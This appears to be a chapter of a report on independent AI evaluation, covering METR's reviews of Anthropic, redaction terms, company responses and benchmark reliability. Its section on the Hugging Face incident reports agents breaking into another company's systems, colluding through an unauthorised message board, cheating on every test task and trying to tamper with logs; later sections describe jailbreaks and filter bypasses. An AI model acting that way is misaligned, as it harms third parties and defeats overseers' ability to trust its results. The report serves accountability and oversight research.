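METR reviewed that section as part of a larger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves evaluators, regulators and the company less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

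*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic shared training metrics, its division of computing power between kinds of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not use the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this as a limitation of the assessment, but METR hadn't asked to use them, and records are more useful than querying the models for assessing the speed of research.

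Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that earlier figures for Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its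 models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from one to two and the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.8 and everything else 0.2. One employee thought hiring was probably the largest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

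*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this very little weight. Its 2025 experiment had shown how wrong such impressions can be, and a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how to describe the result. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

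The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt about an important number. In August, only someone who could compare the private report with the public one would have noticed the omission. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall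 rate of progress.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster.

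Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published benchmarks. That may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it. The public analysis supports some acceleration and is compatible with anything from almost none to nearly three times the old pace. Accepting "about twice" as the best estimate means relying on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

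In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a test of hacking skills. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but the first set of data proved inadequate, so it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They mostly examined the week from 7 to 13 July, using records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR estimates that the AI agents that searched and summarised these records used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's usual prices, and OpenAI covered the cost.

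The investigators concluded that the agents had cooperated on a large scale. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, including by attempting to tamper with logs. They seldom seemed to be trying to hide from people. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join in.

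The investigators could not establish why the agents behaved like this. One unreleased model was responsible for about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's researchers could use it. The investigators therefore couldn't change the instructions or the task to see whether the model did the same again. They also didn't determine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, because they had a fixed list of questions and concentrated on one week.

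A weakness of the investigation was that most of the analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second analyst suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either did this on purpose. But an investigation of possible cooperation between agents shouldn't depend so much on an agent from the same family, and a model from another company would have been a useful check.

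OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that it marked in the text every redaction that was important to the conclusions.

### How an air accident inquiry differs

Indonesia's transport safety committee investigated the first Boeing 737 MAX crash with help from American investigators and Boeing's own engineers. About a year after the crash, it published a final report identifying nine contributing factors, including the design of the flight-control software, a wrongly calibrated sensor and gaps in the airline's maintenance records.

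Boeing's participation shows that an inquiry can use the manufacturer's experts without letting the manufacturer control it. Under the international rules for air accidents, the country where the crash happened normally opens the inquiry, and the investigators control the wreckage and flight recorders and decide how far back to look. OpenAI itself decided whether to have an outside investigation, how long it would last and which records the investigators could see. It deserves credit for inviting them and extending their stay, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

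The two inquiries also differed in how close they came to finding a cause. METR and Redwood Research had something like a flight recorder, because they could read what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it. But they couldn't test the main model in the Hugging Face incident, whereas air investigators can examine a recovered sensor and test an identical one. OpenAI had a good reason to restrict access to a model that had just attacked another company, but it could have allowed a few supervised experiments on computers with no outside connection.

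The investigation at OpenAI was much faster, with a report about six weeks after the period it examined. In aviation, another accident can happen before an inquiry ends, so investigators are supposed to issue a preliminary report within 30 days. The second 737 MAX, for example, crashed while the Indonesian inquiry into the first crash was still under way. A quick first report followed by a longer search for causes would suit AI as well, because developers replace their models so often.

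According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would try to find out what motivated the AI agents involved and how their training and use produced those motives. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them.

A law could let investigators demand evidence, as aviation law does, but a developer can do a good deal to support an investigation without one. Before anything goes wrong, Larch Lite's developer could agree with Kestrel to preserve the logs and a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident. The agreement could also let the investigators extend the period they examine if the evidence leads outside it, and could name an AI system from another developer to help read the records.

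## Publishing the findings and acting on them

After 20 days of testing, Kestrel finds that Larch Lite took over the test network without human help in 18% of its attempts, well above the 10% threshold Kestrel had set beforehand. Others can make little use of this result unless Kestrel explains how it got it, and the result will improve safety only if the developer acts on it.

### What to put in the report

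An outsider who reads "18%" can't tell how much to worry. The figure might come from a model with its safeguards off, or from a version the developer has since replaced. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard form for this background information after reviewing 25 earlier papers and interviewing ten experts. Along those lines, Kestrel might report the following (the entries are invented):

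| Question | Kestrel's entry |
|---|---|
| Who evaluated the model? | Three Kestrel testers; a major donor to Kestrel owns shares in a rival developer |
| Which version? | The release candidate of 4 May and its helpful-only version |
| What access? | Raw chain of thought, output probabilities and filter responses; no activations or further training |
| How long? | 20 working days |
| Which methods? | 40 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each, five set-ups, about $50 of computing per attempt |
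| Who chose and paid the evaluator? | The developer chose Kestrel and supplied $100,000 of computing; donors paid Kestrel's other costs |
| Who could change the report? | The developer saw a draft for a week and removed one paragraph about its filters; no conclusion depended on it |
| When does the result expire? | After any further training, or if the developer gives the model new tools |

Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their limitations and assumptions. Kestrel's biggest assumption is that its test network resembles a real small company's.

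Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how fully they covered each item. A report got two points for full coverage, one for minimal coverage and none if it left the item out. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen of the 20 reports left out access, and none covered it fully. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the company had chosen and paid the evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute wrote seven of the reports, and all seven scored zero on that item.

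The scores measure only how much the reports disclose, so a badly run test could score well if its report was frank. They also predate AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, whose checklist covers some of the missing items. But they suggest that even good evaluators tend to describe their tests and omit their own position.

Developers' reports on their own tests have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's reports on three models from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three reports were among the most detailed available, but they were weak on examples of the test questions and on how the testers had elicited the models' best performance. An outsider needs both to judge whether a low score is reassuring.

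Evaluators shouldn't publish everything. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks them to state their aim and the kind of user the test represents, such as an ordinary customer or a malicious expert. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute favours maximum transparency but would hold back details of weapons tests, cyber datasets and ways round safeguards. Kestrel can publish its success rate and describe its tasks in general terms without releasing a working attack.

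Measure 7.4 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include any available reports from their outside evaluators in the Model Report they send to the AI Office. Signatories must respect confidentiality and let the evaluators keep control over publication, and including a report doesn't mean endorsing it. They must also explain why they chose those evaluators or, if they used none, which exemption applied.

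Measure 7.4 gives the AI Office any reports written by outside evaluators, which are better than the developer's paraphrase, but the public may see only a summary of the Model Report. The measure also doesn't specify what an evaluator's report should contain. If a developer hires outside evaluators but never asks them to write a report, the developer has none to attach.

### Who can edit the report

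In late 2025, developers often had some influence over what outside evaluators published. The Future of Life Institute compiled the terms for publication, largely from the developers' survey responses.

| Developer | Terms in late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the report |
| OpenAI | Evaluators could publish freely on independent tests of a released model; tests before release needed approval |
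| Google DeepMind | The company didn't name its evaluators; its own staff rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports |
| xAI | Evaluators could publish after review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Evaluators could publish without approval once the model was out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No terms given |

OpenAI also had the final say over what its system cards included about outside tests, though it let evaluators check the facts first. Readers should therefore look for the evaluator's own report before relying on a system card's summary.

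METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The agreement covering this work predates Anthropic's current terms and let the company veto the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

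A company's power to veto the publication of a review is a problem even if the company never uses it. The public sees only the reviews that the company allows, so people can't tell whether it has blocked others. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften their criticism.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the terms Anthropic announced in October 2026 for METR's embedded team contain no veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in defined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

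Anthropic had no veto over METR's November assessment, but METR states that the company could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

The right to criticise a redaction helps only if the evaluator uses it. METR (2025) compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's pilot risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In its 2026 exercise with four companies, METR set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies, so the lack of an objection from METR is only weak evidence that a redaction was necessary.

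In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for tighter limits on redaction. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would have to finish within a set time. "Intellectual property" could still cover most of what a frontier company knows about training models. The time limit might do more good, because without one a company can suppress a finding by reviewing it until the model is obsolete.

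### Whether this amounts to oversight

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in the online journal Just Security whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), she promises "some inconvenient questions". The terms address some of the obvious ones better than others.

Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing an unfavourable conclusion, and if it hides the evidence, METR can say so publicly. But unlike oversight bodies in aviation and medicine, METR has no power to delay a release or make the company respond to a finding. Apollo Research, which supports embedded evaluation, warns that it may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

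Publicity puts some pressure on a company, and more if outsiders can see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can instead of only a verdict. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' staff, could form their own views. The public could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra admits that this transparency has limits. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where the investigators described their methods but didn't release their code or the instructions they gave to their AI analysts.

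Brundage and colleagues put more weight on auditors who examine confidential evidence in private and publish conclusions that others can rely on. This only works if people have good reason to trust the auditor. Such trust is hard to establish while nobody accredits or inspects AI evaluators, so for now Cotra's approach seems the better default. If a company must redact the crucial evidence, it could let a second evaluator read the full report and state publicly whether the conclusion follows.

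### How often companies respond

The best data on what happens after evaluation reports are published come from a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, from Harvard's Belfer Center. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026.

The team extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that tests of an identifiable model or developer had revealed something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. It then looked for responses to the 179 findings that met criteria it had set in advance for significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86.0%).

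To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose Kestrel publishes its result on Larch Lite and a new filter would be a proportionate response. The definition would apply like this:

| What the developer does | Does it count? |
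|---|---|
| Announces the filter and credits Kestrel's finding | Yes |
| Announces the filter without mentioning the finding | No |
| Adds the filter and tells nobody | No |
| Thanks Kestrel and promises to look into it | No |

In two of the three cases that don't count, the developer has reduced the danger, so the 86% can include hazards that companies dealt with. A company may keep a repair secret so that attackers don't learn about the weakness, or fix it in the next model without explaining why. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would fall to 43%, but nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion.

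The choice of reports could also make companies look worse than they are, because an evaluator who reports a flaw privately may never publish it if the developer fixes it before release. But some of the 25 documented repairs may not work, since an announcement doesn't prove that anyone retested the model.

Governments did little more than companies. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and had taken binding action in only one case. A government can have good reasons not to legislate over a single test result, but with a rate that low, it is hard to argue that regulators are dealing with the problems companies leave unaddressed.

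The 86% figure is strong evidence about public accountability, though we can learn little from it about how safe the models are. A company needs only a sentence or two to say which finding led to a repair, and companies that make repairs have an obvious interest in publicizing them.

### What companies fixed and what they left

Some of the best-documented fixes followed work by government institutes. In 2025 the British and American institutes attacked successive versions of the filters that Anthropic was preparing for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic redesigned the system instead of blocking only that attack. The same year, the American institute found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could take over the user's session about half the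 time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but the company fixed them within one business day of the report. The product had already launched, so users had been exposed until then.

OpenAI's response to the outside reviews of gpt-oss is a good example for other companies. Reviewers, including METR, made 22 recommendations about how the company tested the model for misuse. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and explained why it rejected others. METR published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers don't have to rely on the company's version.

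These accounts come largely from the developers, who are more likely to publicise problems they have solved. Other reported problems have persisted for a long time. In September 2025 the American institute reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek had already published the model's weights, so it could not fix the copies people had downloaded.

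The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though developers had made some safeguards harder to bypass. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general method of bypassing the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. It would be hard to classify this problem as either fixed or unfixed.

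A company may also be right not to act on a finding, if the risk is small or the fix would do more harm. It should then say that it accepts the risk and explain why, so that others can hold it to those reasons.

### From notice to retest

The time to agree on how the developer will respond is before testing starts, because neither side yet knows whether the result will be embarrassing. Kestrel's contract might set this timetable for a serious finding:

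| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Kestrel sends a named executive the finding, with enough detail to reproduce it |
| 2 | The developer confirms receipt and takes temporary precautions, such as postponing the release |
| 10 | The developer states in writing whether it will repair the flaw, restrict the model or accept the risk, and why |
| 30 | The developer finishes the repair |
| 40 | Kestrel retests the model and reports the result |
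| 60 | Kestrel publishes the finding and the response, without details that would help an attacker |

The right deadline depends on the danger and how long the fix takes. Thirty days is far too long if criminals are already using the flaw, but may be too short if the developer has to retrain the model.

Larch Lite's developer can't easily remove the model's hacking ability, so it adds a filter that halts the model when it starts attacking a network. Kestrel first repeats the attack that worked before, and the filter stops it all 100 times. Kestrel then tries new versions, such as splitting the attack into steps that look like routine maintenance, and 12 of 100 succeed. If the developer had rerun only the original attack, it would have declared the problem solved. Kestrel should also check whether the filter blocks legitimate security work, because if it does, the developer may later switch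 it off under pressure from customers.

If the developer misses a deadline or its answer is inadequate, Kestrel should first take the matter to the company's board. The open letter asks companies to give evaluators prompt, unfiltered access to the board. If the company has signed the White House accord, the natural recipient is the independent board committee that the accord requires.

At many companies it may be unclear who can then order a delay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller safety frameworks from five leading developers sometimes left unclear who had the authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored companies' frameworks between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. It found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do or to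 tell whether it had kept them. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard borrowed from older industries, but a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would already score 54%. Kestrel can avoid some of this vagueness by naming the person who decides in the contract.

The last resort is to go to a regulator, which in the EU is the AI Office. The United States has no equivalent, so publication may be the strongest step available there. The contract should state that its confidentiality terms don't prevent Kestrel from talking to a regulator. EU whistleblower law protects contractors as well as employees, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's AI whistleblower protections mainly cover a developer's own staff.

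### Flaws found by people with no contract

A researcher with an ordinary account has no named executive to write to and no agreed deadline, and may be suspended for reporting a flaw, according to Stanford HAI.

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw customarily tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to make repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities did this in 2023, after discovering that ChatGPT could be made to reveal its training data. When they asked it to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes printed memorised text, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. They also warned that blocking the prompt would not fix the underlying weakness, because the model would still have the data memorised.

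The usual practices for reporting software security flaws don't fully suit AI flaws. A prompt may trigger a flaw only once in 20 tries, so the researcher has to record the model's version, the date, the exact wording and how many attempts succeeded and failed. Many flaws, such as a bias against some job applicants, aren't security problems, so a company's security team may reject the report as outside its responsibilities. A trick that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, so a researcher who warns only that company may leave the others exposed.

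In 2025 Shayne Longpre and many co-authors suggested three changes to how AI flaws are reported: a standard report form, disclosure programmes at each company that protect people who report in good faith, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected developer. The centre would hold working attacks on many companies' models, so it would need security at least as good as theirs. Until such a centre exists, a researcher who finds a flaw in several models can send each company the same report on the same day, with the same publication date.

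## How reliable the evaluations are

Kestrel reported that Larch Lite took over the test network in 18% of attempts. Another competent team with a different harness might have got 40%, or 8%, which is below Kestrel's danger threshold. To judge how far to trust such a figure, a reader needs evidence on whether evaluators tend to agree, whether their tests measure the right thing, and whether past evaluations gave warning of real harm. There is some evidence on all three, but surprisingly little for a field that has published hundreds of reports.

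### Whether evaluators agree

The best public comparison is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's earlier tests had suggested that its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were its most robust. Anthropic also found that o3, one of these reasoning models, was the most robust of the four models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

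The results for o4-mini were less consistent. In OpenAI's tests it resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, better than the Claude models did. In Anthropic's tests it was one of three models that cooperated more readily with misuse. Both results can be right, since a model that resists jailbreaks may still comply with a direct harmful request. But someone who read only one report would have got a misleading impression of the model.

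Scoring also affected the comparison. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but also gave more false answers. Which behaviour is better depends on the measure. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong, and another answers 90 and gets 36 wrong. The first gives fewer false answers, but the second is right more often when it answers (60% of the time against 50%).

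Anthropic's researchers wrote that the science of alignment evaluations "is new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company ran its own tests on the other's models, so the exercise couldn't show whether two teams would get the same score from the same test.

Outsiders can seldom find that out, because they lack the materials to repeat a developer's tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, uses Claude Mythos Preview as its example. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British bodies evaluated the model independently. Yet outsiders still couldn't rerun the safety tests, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods. The paper does credit Anthropic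 with one evaluation that used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents to make the results reproducible. (An agent that searches the live web may find different pages each time.)

Developers and outsiders agree more often on broad verdicts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-5.5 "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors but found no severe problems, and that Apollo Research found no evidence of a substantially higher risk from scheming. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but a wide range of test results would fit such broad verdicts.

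An outside evaluator's agreement with a developer is also weaker evidence when the evaluator depends on the developer's evidence. METR used OpenAI's figures to judge GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, but noted that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

### Whether the tests measure what they claim

A test can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost every paper had at least one weakness in how it defined, tested or scored its subject.

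Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a difference between models was real or due to chance.

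About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on easily obtained material, and another 27% relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers. A hacking test assembled from old competition puzzles could mislead similarly, because puzzles are written to be solvable.

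When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so small differences between the percentages mean little. Most of the benchmarks also measured general abilities rather than safety.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Only two tested for unanticipated risks. For 166, the main or only result was a pass rate, in which a rude reply and a usable bomb recipe each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

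Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Suppose Larch Lite refuses 95% of test requests about poisons and 95% of those about harassment. If one real message in 100,000 concerns poisons and one in 1,000 concerns harassment, the model would comply with about 0.5 requests per million messages about poisons and 50 about harassment. The estimate holds only if real users ask in much the same way as the testers did. Evaluators would still have to weigh severity, since one answer about poisons could do more damage than many about harassment.

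Both reviews cover published benchmarks, which are only part of what specialist evaluators use. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network, for example, is much closer to a real task than most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. But developers also rely on public benchmarks in their system cards, and some of the most realistic tests have become less common. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a controlled trial with human participants to test whether its flagship model helped people cause harm. Anthropic had run such a trial for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7.

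### Whether outsiders do better than developers

Third parties describe their evaluations of social harms in far more detail than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. It scored each on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

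| Subject | Developers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Reporting has declined | Thorough |
| Hate speech and other sensitive content | Their most consistent subject | Thorough |
| Unequal performance between groups | Varies greatly by company | Thorough |
| Environmental costs | Fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023 | Limited by what developers disclose |
| Privacy | Sparse | Held back by a lack of reliable methods |
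| Financial costs | Sparse | Limited by what developers disclose |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | In 8% of release reports | Almost nothing |

Developers may neglect a subject for political or commercial reasons, not only because it is difficult. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely in the latest release that Reuel and colleagues examined. One of the developers' staff they interviewed said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

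The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates the outsiders' advantage. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every subject it skipped. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, whose authors have to explain their methods to get published. They scored how much each source reported, not whether the evaluation was sound. They left out developers' joint work with METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute because it concerned other risks, so the figures can't show whether outsiders are better at testing for weapons or loss of control.

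Outside evaluators may be most useful when they test for different things than the developer does. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models included scenarios about whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour, and OpenAI valued them because they went beyond what it prioritised internally. But outside evaluators concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese, so a less famous model may get little scrutiny from anyone but its developer.

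### Whether evaluations foresee harm

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. Researchers had been publishing tests for sycophancy since at least 2023, but OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks included none. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results looked good. OpenAI published its first sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5 that August.

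GPT-4o is also the subject of a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Developers were already testing how their models answered messages about suicide, but mostly in short exchanges. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which these tests mostly left out.

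Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, from ordinary photographs. Testers can easily check whether an image tool will undress an adult, and they can use pictures of people who don't exist. Checking whether it will make sexual images of children is much harder, because making one can be a crime even for a tester. Britain proposed a legal exemption for authorised testers only in November 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 covered topics such as deception and knowledge of weapons, and didn't specify any outside testing before release.

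Evaluators came closer to predicting the Hugging Face incident. METR had warned about small rogue deployments and about GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating, so it had identified the right kind of behaviour. But most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't show how the unreleased one would behave.

These cases don't show how often evaluations succeed, because failures make the news, while a harm that an evaluation prevented goes unrecorded, except perhaps in a system card. Nobody has systematically compared evaluators' warnings with what happened later, so the number of false alarms is also unknown. Still, two of the failures involved well-known problems that developers could have tested for with existing methods, which suggests that choosing what to test matters at least as much as inventing better tests.

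No study has yet shown that models cause less harm when outsiders evaluate them. Simply comparing evaluated models with others would be misleading. Outsiders mostly test the most capable and popular models, which have more opportunities to cause harm, so evaluated models might have a worse record even if evaluation helped. But companies that invite evaluators may be more careful in other ways, which would make evaluation look more useful than it is. Researchers would also need to know how often each model causes harm per user, and companies don't publish that.

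No one has run an experiment on AI evaluation like the one on Gujarat's pollution auditors. A regulator could do so by choosing at random which minor model updates get a full outside evaluation, then counting serious incidents over the following year. The experiment would need many updates, because serious incidents are rare, and it would provide little evidence about catastrophes. Researchers also haven't established how much more accurate evaluators become with deeper access, or how well a low score on a biological weapons test predicts that a model is safe to release.

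### What company ratings measure

Ratings of companies mostly measure what the companies do and disclose, not how much harm follows. The Future of Life Institute's index, the best known, grades nine developers in six areas. Three of the six criteria for risk assessment concern outsiders:

- whether independent experts check the company's own tests and its interpretation of them
- whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to the model before release
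- whether the company rewards people who report flaws

For testing before release, the index considers evaluators' affiliation and their freedom to choose methods, use the model and publish.

| Company and model | Outside testers before release | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American institutes and others | C+ |
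| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified | D− |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | F |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention | F |

Meta named the most testers but got a lower grade than Anthropic, which named one. The grade covers each company's own testing as well as external testing, which the index does not grade separately. The experts on the panel could weight the criteria as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

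The index lists no independent review of companies' own tests for any of the nine models. But METR had reviewed two Anthropic risk reports on Opus 4.6 months earlier. The index probably omits this work because it is based on documents about Opus 4.7, so a blank entry doesn't mean a company has never had an outside review.

The bigger weakness is that the Future of Life Institute relies on public documents and companies' survey answers, and has to assume they are true. In the previous edition, xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, the longest period any company gave, but didn't name the testers. This year xAI didn't return the survey, so its lower grade could reflect worse testing, less openness or both.

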